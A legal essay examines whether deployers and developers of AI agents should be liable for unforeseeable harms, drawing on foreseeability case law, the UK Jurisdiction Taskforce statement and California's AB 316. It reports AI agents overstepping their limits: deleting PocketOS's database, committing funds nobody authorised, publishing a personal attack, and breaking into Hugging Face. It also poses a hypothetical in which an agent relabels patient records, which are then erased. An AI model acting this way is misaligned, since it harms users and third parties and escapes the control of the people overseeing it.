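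One problem with the argument is that what a firm can foresee depends partly on how hard it looks. The economist Steven Shavell, whom Rachum-Twaig cites, argued that strict liability always gives people the right incentive to find out about the risks they create. Rachum-Twaig replies that with AI the information may be technologically impossible to get, which is true of some failures but not of all.

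The other problem is that the hospital figures depend on the firm knowing roughly what its agent's accidents will cost. But a firm that expects its agent to kill someone every ten years can hardly call the death unforeseeable. If the firm has no idea what the accidents will cost, it can't do the calculation, and it might be scared off a safe agent or go ahead with a dangerous one. The deterrence argument is therefore weaker than the fairness argument for the failures that the excuse is supposed to cover.

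### The English legal statement

The nearest thing to official support for the excuse comes from England, where the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a legal statement on July 7, 2026 about harm that people cause unintentionally through AI. A senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, and six barristers drafted the statement in consultation with a wider group of experts. The statement does not bind any court, but Burges Salmon points out that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

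The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

If a criminal stabs someone, the maker of the knife is generally not liable, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation between the maker and the injury. A firm might argue that an AI system's autonomous acts break the chain too, since they resemble a person's decisions in some ways. But a victim cannot sue an AI system as they could a criminal, so if the system's acts always broke the chain, there might be nobody left to hold responsible.

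The taskforce therefore treats liability as the normal result and the excuse as an exception. A firm would also have to show that the *kind* of act was unforeseeable, not just the exact steps. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the factors that would decide this: the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision that someone exercised "or should have" exercised. A hospital that let its agent run unsupervised would have a weak case on the last factor.

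When nobody was at fault, the taskforce's position is close to Holmes's. English law imposes strict liability for defective products, but the taskforce expects this to apply to AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical object. Otherwise "the risk of harm lies where it falls". A patient harmed by scheduling software would probably fall outside the product rules and so have to prove fault. That could change, because the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing how product liability should apply to software.

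The taskforce thought that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products, are less likely to be liable than developers of narrow applications. Yet Pinsent Masons takes the statement to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The two views seem to conflict, because the leading agents are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Both can be right if the first is mainly about what other people do with a model and the second is about what the model does unprompted. On that reading, having built a general-purpose model would do little to reduce a developer's liability when its agent deletes a database that nobody asked it to delete.

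Some English defendants could not use the excuse at all, because they owe a non-delegable duty, which a person cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else, however carefully chosen. A hospital's duty to its patients is a standard example. According to Freshfields, using AI does not displace such duties. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final statement discusses them more fully than the draft did. The heart patient's family might therefore win in England even if the hospital had no reason to suspect its agent.

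### "The AI did it"

A cruder defence is that the firm is not responsible because the AI system acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount later, when the airline's policy required him to ask before the flight. Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

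*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cites the Air Canada case as an attempt at this defence. The committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, so the bill was a precaution. The bill became section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The section bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

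The version the committee considered in June 2025 contained only that prohibition. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. The Senate amended the bill on September 2 to clarify what defendants could still argue, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The final text allows "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". It also lets a defendant show that someone else was partly at fault.

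The hospital firm therefore cannot argue to a California jury that it owes nothing because the agent reordered the list by itself, but it can argue that no careful hospital would have expected the agent to do so. The same facts will often support both arguments, since a firm trying to show it was surprised will describe how the agent acted without being asked. Judges may have to tell juries that they can use this evidence to decide what the firm should have expected, but not to treat the agent as the responsible party.

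The statute leaves some doubt about who has to prove whether a failure was foreseeable. Defendants normally have to prove an affirmative defence, as drivers do when they say they blacked out, and the statute mentions foreseeability under that heading. But according to the committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims, and in negligence those elements involve foreseeability. If neither side can explain the agent's behavior, the burden of proof could decide the case.

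### The argument that AI is unforeseeable by definition

Rachum-Twaig goes further than the taskforce. He uses "robot" to include software with no physical body, and limits his argument to AI that acts in ways its designers cannot predict or cannot explain. He says that if designers could work out every choice in advance, they would write ordinary rules and not need AI. They can add a few fixed prohibitions, such as a rule against killing, but adding enough rules to make every act predictable would defeat the purpose of machine learning.

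He accepts that the kind of harm is often foreseeable even when the act is not. If a self-driving car runs a red light for no apparent reason, nobody should be surprised that someone gets hurt. But he expects advanced systems to be able to cause almost any type of harm. Courts would then have to either call these harms unforeseeable, which would leave many victims without a remedy, or call everything foreseeable, so that the test no longer excused anyone.

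In negligence, he thinks the main difficulty is deciding whether anyone was careless. Learned Hand's formula requires estimates of the probability and size of the harm, and no one can estimate either without knowing what the system may do. It is also hard to identify a suitable precaution other than not using the system. Even if a court finds carelessness, the surprising nature of the harm may break the causal link to the defendant.

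This argument weakens the excuse it is meant to support. The excuse covers a driver who had no reason to think she was at risk. A deployer who says that AI is unpredictable by nature admits knowing that it might do something unexpected, and so is more like a driver with a diagnosis, or the man with the unruly horse. Rachum-Twaig also acknowledges that his definition may not fit the AI of his time, and that simpler or more constrained systems can be largely predictable. A hospital would therefore have to show that its own agent had behaved unforeseeably before relying on the definition.

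His solution doesn't excuse careless firms either. He would presume the designer or operator negligent, and therefore liable, unless it had met certain standards set in advance. These might require it to monitor the system for abnormal behavior, warn people who could be hurt, build in a way to shut the system down, and keep repairing it after release. If the firm had met the standards, the injured person would have to prove actual negligence, perhaps using the monitoring data. These measures suit unforeseeable failures because none requires knowing in advance what will go wrong. For example, an alarm for unusual changes to a surgery list could catch an error that nobody had imagined.

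Other recent writers accept part of the case for the excuse, but none of the following positions would protect every defendant permanently. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that courts can usually assign responsibility if either the user controls what a system does or the manufacturer can foresee it, and that highly autonomous systems reduce both control and foreseeability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that the foreseeability requirement makes negligence hard to apply to people who use agents, but that this will become less of an obstacle as the dangers become better known. Yao would excuse the user when an agent abandons the user's goal and pursues another, but would hold the developer strictly liable for building a system that could do that.

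### How far a deployer resembles a driver

Most deployers did not design their model, just as a driver did not design her brain. The comparison is weaker for developers, including companies like OpenAI that run agents they have trained, because they did design the model. Building a model is not negligent in itself, but it involves decisions about training and testing that a court can examine.

Every deployer decides how much the agent may do, and legally this matters most. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He had not asked for that and may well not have foreseen it. In Yao's analysis, the important question is whether anyone had set a spending limit or required his approval for large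 commitments. If he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts, he might share the blame.

Courts already look for a driver's fault in her earlier decisions, especially the decision to drive. A deployer makes many more such decisions: which systems the agent can reach, whether it can delete things, who approves its actions and who can stop it. Carelessly granting a permission is still unreasonable, even if the failure that follows was unforeseeable. Supervising the agent afterwards can't replace care in these decisions, because some failures, like the nine-second PocketOS deletion, are over too quickly for anyone to intervene.

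A deployer can often run an agent through the same task many times in simulation to see whether it fails, whereas a driver cannot find out that way whether she will have a seizure. Reasonable care may require such testing where the stakes are high and testing takes little time or money. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot credibly call an outcome unforeseeable if its own system could have predicted it, just as a drug company cannot if its clinical data predicted a side effect. This argument is convincing when the system had flagged the risk in its logs. It is less convincing when the model could have identified the risk but nobody had asked it to, although asking an agent what might go wrong is an easy precaution.

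Testing can also help the deployer, because a long series of realistic tests is direct evidence of how an agent behaves, whereas a driver's clean medical history often shows only that the driver has had no symptoms. A small firm that buys an agent from a large developer may be unable to run such tests, in which case it matters what the firm could have learned from others.

One published failure of an AI agent can put thousands of deployers on notice at once, whereas one driver's seizure does not put other drivers on notice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers are already on notice that agents can exceed their instructions and do unauthorised, irreversible things. Enough such incidents have been published, it argues, that a deployer knows, or ought to know, of the danger. On this view, a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a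 way to withdraw it. A deployer could still face a truly new failure, but would find it difficult to plead surprise merely because an agent did something drastic that nobody had requested.

The fairness argument is weaker for a firm, too. A healthy driver could avoid strict liability only by giving up driving, as the Ohio appeal judges pointed out in Gobbo's case. If a hospital gives up its scheduling agent, its staff go back to making the list. That may be slower and even more dangerous, but it does not restrict anyone's life in the same way. The lost benefits should still count in deciding what care was reasonable.

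The excuse is most persuasive when a deployer has taken every precaution that the known dangers justified and the agent has still caused harm. Many deployers will not be in that position, because one precaution often guards against several dangers. Suppose the hospital knew that its agent sometimes confused patients with the same name, and that this danger alone justified paying a nurse to check the list each day. The hospital was careless to do without the nurse, who would also have noticed a heart patient near the bottom of the list. It could have prevented this second error without foreseeing it. The hospital could still argue that it should not pay for this death, because it was careless about a different danger.

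## The case that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable

Whether the hospital wins that argument depends on how a court describes the danger. Confusing two patients who share a name is a different mistake from moving a heart patient down the list for no known reason. But in both cases an agent has put a patient in the wrong place, which is the error a nurse checks the list to catch.

Some writers on AI liability think courts should use the broader wording. They build on the established rule in negligence that a careless defendant is liable for harm of a foreseeable kind, even if nobody could have foreseen how it would happen.

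### The paraffin lamp and the asbestos cover

Before 1961, English law could make a careless defendant pay for harm that nobody would have expected, as long as the carelessness led to it directly. That year the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some other countries and territories, rejected that approach in *The Wagon Mound*. It held that the damage must be of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. Two cases from 1963 show how much the result can depend on what counts as the same kind of damage.

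One afternoon in November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unguarded while they went for tea. The hole was nine feet deep, covered by a tent and surrounded by four lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent and climbed down with it. After they came out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole. Some of the paraffin turned to vapour and exploded, flames shot up thirty feet, and the boy fell in and was severely burned.

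In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp left by workmen exploded. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, even though the trial judge thought the workmen should have expected children to play with the lamps and hurt themselves. All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed with the Scottish courts. Lord Reid said that the lamp was "a known source of danger" and that its unpredictable behaviour was no defence. A defendant escapes liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable. Lord Jenkins pointed out that, on the Scottish courts' reasoning, a boy who spilled burning paraffin on his clothes would win, but a boy whose lamp exploded in his face would get nothing.

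Nine months later, the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory heated metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Somebody accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men came closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and injured people nearby, including Doughty, who had come to give the foreman a message. Later experiments showed that the cover's material released water at such temperatures, and the water turned to steam. Factories had used these covers for more than twenty years without anyone realising this.

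Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*, the Edinburgh case. He argued that the eruption was a more dramatic version of a foreseeable accident, since everyone knew that an object falling into the bath could splash the liquid and burn someone. The court rejected this argument. Lord Pearce, who had sat in *Hughes* and called that explosion "but a variant of the foreseeable", thought it "quite unrealistic" to treat the eruption as a variant of splashing.

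The two decisions are hard to reconcile on the injury alone, because the boy and Doughty were both burned. The court in *Doughty* treated the mechanism as part of the kind of harm, and so distinguished a splash from a chemical eruption. If the House of Lords had distinguished burning liquid from exploding vapour in the same way, the boy would have lost.

Lord Justice Diplock gave a better reason for the result in *Doughty*. The employer had no reason to think the cover dangerous, so it would not have been careless even if it had lowered the cover into the bath on purpose. Its only duty was to avoid splashing people, and no splash touched Doughty. The Post Office workmen, by contrast, were careless to leave the site unguarded. Even so, the Privy Council doubted the *Doughty* decision in 2004, according to the case summary *Doughty v Turner Ltd*.

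A later case depended even more openly on how the risk was described. Sutton council, in London, had left a derelict boat on its land. Some boys jacked it up to repair it, the jack went through the rotten wood, and one of them was hurt. The summary *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley* quotes Lord Woolf's view, in the Court of Appeal in 1998, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen an accident from boys working under a propped-up boat. He thought it was foreseeable only that smaller children would play on the boat and fall through. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 2000. According to E-Law Resources' *Jolley v Sutton [2000] 1 WLR 1082*, it described the risk as children meddling with the boat "at the risk of some physical injury", a description that covered the boys' accident.

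The council had admitted that it should have removed the boat because children might suffer minor injuries. According to the Law Gazette, Lord Hoffmann and Lord Hobhouse thought it relevant whether avoiding a risk would have cost too much. Removing the boat would have prevented the serious injury at no extra cost. Similarly, the hospital without a nurse should have paid for a daily check because of the mix-ups over names, and the same check would have saved the heart patient. A court that followed *Jolley* would have good reason to hold the hospital liable.

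The rule helps someone less if they cannot explain the accident at all. In *Muir v Glasgow Corporation*, a 1943 case that the judges in *Hughes* discussed, a man carrying a tea urn let it slip, for reasons nobody discovered, and scalded some children. One judge thought it impossible to say whether the manageress should have expected a risk that nobody could identify. Lord Reid distinguished *Hughes* because everyone knew what had set off the explosion. The heart patient's family does not know why the agent reordered the list, so the hospital might use *Muir* against them. They could reply that it is enough to know that the agent moved the patient and nobody was checking.

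### Categories of harm for AI

Herbosch applies the simplest form of the rule to AI. Anyone who uses an AI system knows that it may make mistakes, and usually knows what kind of harm a mistake would do. A diagnostic tool may misread a scan, and an autonomous car may crash. A deployer that relies on the system therefore takes a risk, and the issue is whether taking it was reasonable. An error alone doesn't make the deployer negligent, just as a patient's death alone doesn't make a doctor negligent.

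In Herbosch's account, a careful deployer picks an agent that suits the task and supervises it properly. If nobody can supervise the agent, because it acts too fast or cannot explain itself, the question becomes whether the deployer should have started using it or kept using it. He would sometimes relax the standard for people who watch a system do routine work, since humans are bad at staying alert for a rare error.

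Herbosch limits his claim to "weak" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. He accepts that more autonomous systems might one day behave so unexpectedly that even the kind of harm would be unforeseeable. Some agents already come close to this. A firm worried about its coding agent will think of bugs and lost files, but probably not of the agent publishing a personal attack on a software maintainer, as one did in February 2026.

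Even when an agent has many abilities, its deployer can sometimes foresee the kind of harm it may cause, because what it can damage depends largely on what the deployer has connected it to. An agent that can change stored files may destroy data, one that can publish may harm reputations, and one that can pay may lose money. A deployer can list these harms without predicting any particular behavior. This method works less well when an agent gains access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

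The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose 2024 article Abungu summarises, focuses more on developers. Weil accepts that some AI failures are fairly predictable. Others are much less so, including misuse by criminals and complicated cases of misalignment, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Judges could easily disagree about whether the resulting injuries were foreseeable. Weil would have them interpret foreseeability broadly when they consider proximate cause, and hold the developer liable if it should have anticipated the general risk.

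American precedent gives this view some support. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, an old railway case that Abungu cites, a collision sent an engine around a circular track and into a second crash, which injured a passenger. The court held that the injury was foreseeable even though it came about in an unusual way.

### Abungu's argument about design choices

Abungu agrees with Weil and Herbosch that unpredictability should not defeat a negligence claim, but thinks they do not fully explain why it should make courts read foreseeability more broadly instead of more narrowly. Abungu's explanation is that developers chose to make their systems unpredictable.

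The argument starts from how engineers define a component. They specify its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignore the rest. Decisions about what to ignore are "abstraction choices". Andrew Selbst and two colleagues, whom Abungu follows, give the example of a coffee machine. Water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and the designer does not consider where the water comes from.

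On this account, a developer that trains a huge neural network for accuracy has chosen to ignore whether anyone can explain the network's outputs. It could have used a simpler model, such as a decision tree, whose steps a person can follow. Similarly, a developer that uses reinforcement learning sets a reward and lets the model find its own way to earn it, which means giving up control over how the model will handle each situation. Abungu concludes that a firm should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that its own decisions caused. American courts sometimes shift the burden of proof onto a defendant whose conduct has left the injured person without evidence, and Abungu thinks the same reasoning applies here.

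Abungu considers three replies:

- *Unpredictability is inherent in complex systems.* Abungu answers that building such systems, and ignoring known risks in them, is still a choice.
- *Companies invest heavily in understanding their models.* Abungu regards this as a late repair to systems that they designed mainly for performance.
- *The whole industry builds models this way.* Courts have long held that a common practice can be careless.

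Abungu's answer about industry practice is legally sound, but the answer about inherent unpredictability doesn't fully support Abungu's conclusion. Abungu admits that the simpler models are usually less accurate and harder to scale. For an agent that plans its own work, the realistic alternative is often a less autonomous system or no agent at all. The premise does show that developers knowingly accepted unpredictability, which is a good reason not to let them claim that unpredictable behavior in general surprised them. But the benefits may have justified accepting it, so doing so wasn't necessarily careless.

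Abungu's proposal has three parts:

1. Courts should keep the existing law wherever it already gives injured people a fair chance. Oregon's courts, for example, in effect presume foreseeability when they decide duty.
2. Where judges decide duty by examining the particular accident, as in New York, they should recognise a general category instead. It would cover any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed.
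3. Juries should go on examining the detailed facts when they decide breach and proximate cause, so that a careful developer can still win.

Some states, such as Iowa and Nebraska, presume a duty but let judges set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would allow that only in extraordinary cases, such as a serious threat to national security.

The hospital example shows why Abungu concentrates on duty. The patient's family sues the developer, which says the error arose from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Steenson (2023) notes in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* that in some states duty depends on whether the specific harm was foreseeable. A judge there could end the case before a jury hears how the developer tested its agent. Under Abungu's category, the family would get past the duty stage by showing that a malfunction or misalignment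 killed the patient.

Abungu says of foreseeability that "the problem lies at the gate, not beyond it". This seems too confident, because Abungu accepts that a claim can fail at proximate cause if the chain of events was unexpected. A developer that loses its argument about duty can therefore repeat it to the jury. Abungu thinks juries treat both sides fairly but gives no figures on their verdicts. Weil's broader reading of proximate cause would keep an unexpected chain of events from defeating a claim, and the two proposals together would protect injured people better than either alone.

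### One accident described at four levels

Suppose a hospital tells an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent may move, resize and relabel anything in the hospital's account without asking, but it has no permission to delete. It notices that patient records take up expensive storage, labels them as test data and moves them to a cheaper area. A forgotten rule in that area erases test data after thirty days. The only backups mirror the main records, so they are erased too. The next day a woman arrives unconscious. The doctors cannot see that she is allergic to penicillin, so they give it to her and she dies. No agent is known to have lost data this way before.

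| Description of the harm | Could a careful hospital have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system causes damage. | Yes, as could anyone who uses AI for anything. |
| An agent with control over stored records makes them unavailable, and a patient is hurt. | Yes. Treatment depends on records, and an agent had already deleted PocketOS's whole database. |
| An agent that cannot delete records causes another program to delete them. | Perhaps. It depends on earlier incidents and on what the hospital's engineers knew. |
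| An agent labels records as test data, and a thirty-day rule erases them and their backups. | No. |

The facts are the same in every row. A court would find the death unforeseeable if it asked about the exact sequence, but not if it asked about lost records. *Hughes* supports asking about lost records, because the agent's control over storage was a known source of danger that operated in an unexpected way.

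The hospital would have a better chance of relying on *Doughty* if it had let the agent change only the labels, and its staff had used labels only to sort bills. Everyone might then have thought the agent's power harmless, as the factory thought the cover harmless. But an engineer could have found the deletion rule by looking in the hospital's own account, whereas it took laboratory experiments to discover what was wrong with the cover.

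### Whether a broad enough description makes everything foreseeable

The main objection to this view is that if "an AI system causes damage" is a specific enough description of the harm, every failure is foreseeable and the test excludes nothing. Rachum-Twaig raised this worry about advanced AI, and the judges in *Doughty* had a similar one. Diplock said that if the defendants were liable whenever something exploded in the bath, however carefully they had checked that the object was safe, they could use their furnace only "at their peril", which would amount to strict liability.

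Abungu's category comes close to the broadest description, because misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly everything that can go wrong with an agent. It leaves out financial losses and injuries that an agent causes while working as intended.

Abungu replies that the category of harm only decides whether there was a duty, and that the injured person still has to prove the rest. The need to prove breach is a real limit on liability. The dead woman's family must identify a precaution the hospital should have taken, such as requiring approval before the agent moved patient records or keeping a backup it could not touch. Showing that agents sometimes hurt people is not enough. If the hospital did everything reasonable and the records still vanished, it was not careless, and a broad description of the harm would not help the family.

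In that situation, this view leads to the same result as the case for excusing unforeseeable failures. The two views differ when a hospital kept no separate backup and then says nobody could have predicted the problem with the label.

If a case gets past the duty stage, a developer that might otherwise have ended it early would have to hand over documents, pay experts and perhaps go to trial, and some would settle weak claims to avoid this. Abungu thinks fears for innovation are overstated, partly because injuries from autonomous agents involve only a small share of AI applications. This argument will weaken if hospitals, factories and transport firms come to rely on agents.

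Another reply to the objection is that courts should describe the harm by the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. This is the Restatement's test, which defeats the claim over the gun dropped on someone's foot. Keeping no separate backup was careless because the hospital might lose records that patients needed. The woman's death falls within that risk, even though the label was a surprise. If the hospital's only lapse had been to set no limit on the agent's spending, the claim should fail, because a spending limit is meant to prevent a large bill. It should fail even if a limit would by chance have stopped the agent in time.

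This is the stronger reply. It rules out "an AI system causes damage" as a description, since using AI is not careless merely because something might go wrong. It also prevents the defendant from insisting that the exact sequence of events had to be foreseeable. But it doesn't settle every case. The risk of knocking a cover into molten cyanide could be described as "a splash" or as "hot liquid leaving the bath". The two courts in *Jolley* both accepted that the boat was dangerous to children but described the danger differently. *Jolley* suggests that in such cases there is little reason to choose the narrow description if a precaution the defendant should have taken anyway would have prevented a broadly similar injury at no extra cost.

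Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, two legal scholars whose work Abungu discusses, doubt that negligence liability for unforeseeable harm makes anyone more careful. Abungu concedes this has some force, but thinks developers might respond by taking general precautions, such as making their models more transparent. The cloud example supports Abungu, since a separate backup would have saved the records whether or not the hospital had imagined the problem with the label.

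### Extending the argument to deployers

Abungu's rule applies to developers, and its premise does not fit most deployers, which did not design the models they use.

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane gives a reason for treating ordinary people and the creators of AI systems differently. People can often guess what other people will do because they share a biology, many experiences and often a culture. AI systems can sound human while behaving in ways no person would, which misleads the people who use them. Rane therefore argues that ordinary people should not have to foresee harmful AI actions. Creators, however, can study and test their systems, and they know to expect surprises.

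This is a strong argument against blaming a patient or a casual user. It is weaker against blaming a business deployer, because the kind-of-harm rule does not require anyone to predict an agent's behavior. A hospital knows what happens to patients when their records disappear, even if it has no idea what might make an agent lose them. Rane would also judge each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew of the system's tendencies, and those parties could include a well-informed deployer.

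The best argument for extending the rule is Herbosch's point about reliance. A deployer's decisions about an agent's tasks, access and supervision create risks, just as a developer's training decisions do. The deployer's decisions also determine much of the harm that can follow, so it is fair to hold a careless deployer liable for the kinds of harm those decisions make likely. This supports liability for careless permissions and supervision, but not for a hidden flaw in the model that the deployer could not have caught with reasonable precautions.

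A deployer must also owe the injured person a duty. Herbosch notes that no special duty applies to everyone who uses AI, so a court looks at the relationship between the parties. Hospitals owe a duty to their patients, and people generally have to take reasonable care not to create a risk of physical injury.

Abungu deliberately leaves out financial losses. The legal scholar Christian Witting, whom Abungu cites, argues that money cannot undo a bodily injury, that an injured person's dependants often suffer too, and that shareholders can cope better with a loss. These reasons do not help a car-rental firm that could not take bookings because an agent had deleted PocketOS's database. The firm could easily show that lost business was a foreseeable kind of harm, but it would have difficulty persuading a court that anyone owed it a duty to prevent that loss. It would probably do better to rely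 on its contract with PocketOS.

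## The case for liability without foreseeability

If a hospital takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still kills a patient, a negligence claim fails. Some writers think the hospital should pay anyway, because it chose to use the agent and keeps the money the agent saves, while the patient had no say. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that handing certain decisions to machines wrongs the people affected even when doing so is reasonable, and that the law should require compensation for the resulting harm.

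Several existing kinds of strict liability could cover such a case. All still depend on foresight to some degree, though often not foresight of the failure itself.

### Harm that is characteristic of an enterprise

An employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). Deciding which acts belong to the job is often hard. Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, gave an influential answer in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1968).

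In March 1963 a Coast Guard ship, the *Tamaroa*, was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. A seaman named Lane came back drunk from shore leave just after midnight. As he walked along the drydock wall, he turned three large wheels about twenty times each, for reasons nobody discovered. The wheels let water into the drydock's tanks. About forty minutes later the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall, and parts of the drydock sank. The drydock's owner sued the government, which pointed out that Lane had not been trying to serve his employer.

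Friendly thought that courts had stretched this test of motive until it was artificial. He held the government liable because a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for "accidents which may fairly be said to be characteristic ...".

Friendly kept foreseeability but changed what an employer had to foresee. In negligence, the relevant dangers are those a careful person would guard against. Friendly instead considered the harm an employer should expect over the long run even if it takes every reasonable precaution. Because sailors drink, it was foreseeable that some of those crossing the drydock would damage something. It did not matter that nobody could have predicted what Lane did with the wheels. This is close to the rule that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, except that the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

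The government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because a sailor in a bar creates no special risk. It also would not have been liable if he had recognised the drydock's guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because that would have concerned his private life.

Lane's unblemished record did not help the government, and eight months without a failure would not help the hospital. Software that ranks surgical patients will sometimes rank them badly, so the heart patient's death is characteristic of using it. Friendly admitted that his rule "lacks sharp contours", and the test is harder to apply when an agent does something entirely new. If a coding agent interfered with a stranger's insulin pump, a court would have little experience to help it decide whether that was characteristic of coding agents.

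### Treating an agent like an employee

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) would extend vicarious liability to AI and remove the limit that protected employers from liability for what employees did in their private lives. An AI system has no private life, because everything it does is for its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. It may take extreme measures to finish a task, which Lior calls "excessive loyalty", but those measures are still part of its job. An AI system also has no money, so an injured person can recover only from a principal.

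Yao compares an agent that drifts from its user's goal to an employee on a "frolic", an outing for the employee's own purposes for which the employer is not liable. Yao would therefore excuse the user and hold the developer strictly liable. The comparison is reasonable for a private individual who could not have supervised the agent. It is less convincing for a business, since agents are known to drift, and under Friendly's test the business would have to pay for the resulting harm.

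Lior's rule still depends on knowledge in some cases, much as negligence does, because a court must decide who the principal is. Lior would choose whoever had the most control over the agent and the best opportunity to supervise it. One example is based on a 2016 accident in which a security robot ran over a small child at a Californian mall. If the mall owned and operated the robot, the mall would be the principal. But the designer would share liability if it already knew of the malfunction and had not updated the software.

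Lior is stricter in another example, where a technology company adopts a hiring algorithm's discriminatory recommendations. Lior accepts that the company could not have predicted the discrimination, but would still hold it liable if it had chosen what the algorithm should look for.

The comparison with employees is incomplete, since an employer is usually liable only if the employee did something wrong. Jordan Marcum's employer was not liable when she had a seizure at the wheel, because she had not been negligent. A court would therefore need some way to decide when an AI agent has acted wrongly.

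Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI system. A human scheduler who moved a man with a failing heart far down the list for no reason would be careless, since anyone doing that job could foresee the result. On this principle, the hospital would be liable if its agent did the same, even if the hospital could not have foreseen the agent's mistake. The danger to the patient would only have to be foreseeable to a competent scheduler. The family would still lose if a careful human might have made the same mistake, for example because the referral letter did not mention the heart condition.

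Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that such proposals sound like negligence but amount to strict liability for the humans involved. Ayres and Balkin would accept negligence, strict liability or an even more demanding duty, depending on the AI system's role. If a chatbot defames someone, for example, they would hold its designers liable only for careless design or training. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also argue that courts can use existing doctrines, including *respondeat superior*, to attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or firms.

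### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* extends this rule to any activity that is not in common usage and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

The blasting company does not have to foresee which house will crack, but people must already know that blasting is dangerous. An activity that everyone reasonably believes to be safe does not qualify, so this rule is little help with a danger that nobody has recognised. Liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), the noise and vibration of blasting frightened mother mink on a farm into killing their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused the farmer compensation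 because the danger of blasting comes from flying debris and violent shocks.

Running a scheduling agent would probably fail the test. If a nurse checks the list, the remaining risk may be small, and such agents may soon be as common as other hospital software. Ramakrishnan points out that common usage rules out this kind of strict liability under the third *Restatement*, whereas it was only one of six factors under the second.

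Ramakrishnan discusses a version for especially dangerous AI that Weil and another legal scholar, Renee Henson, have defended. The rule might cover a model's ability to design new pathogens, but not its ability to send email quickly. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw this line. If the ability to attack critical infrastructure counts as abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software, or in simple software, does too. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to argue that developing them is uncommon.

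Courts have generally refused to apply this liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. A deployer is therefore a more natural defendant than a developer that only sells access to a model. A company testing agents that can hack, as OpenAI was in July 2026, is using them itself, and few firms do that. But the rule requires physical harm, so it would probably not cover a break-in that only exposed data or cost money.

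### Tigers, dogs and the one-bite rule

The owner of a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls someone, even if it had always been gentle, because everyone knows that tigers are dangerous. But under the common law, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the dog had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Lawyers often call this the one-bite rule because a first bite usually gives the owner that knowledge, though a dog that has repeatedly lunged at visitors may have given enough warning without biting anyone. Many American states have replaced the rule for dog bites by statute. In California, the owner is liable even without any warning.

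The one-bite rule resembles the excuse for drivers in that an owner with no warning is liable only for negligence, but the two differ after a warning. A driver who knows he has epilepsy is liable only if it was unreasonable for him to drive. An owner who knows her dog is dangerous must pay if it bites, even if keeping the dog was reasonable and she took every precaution.

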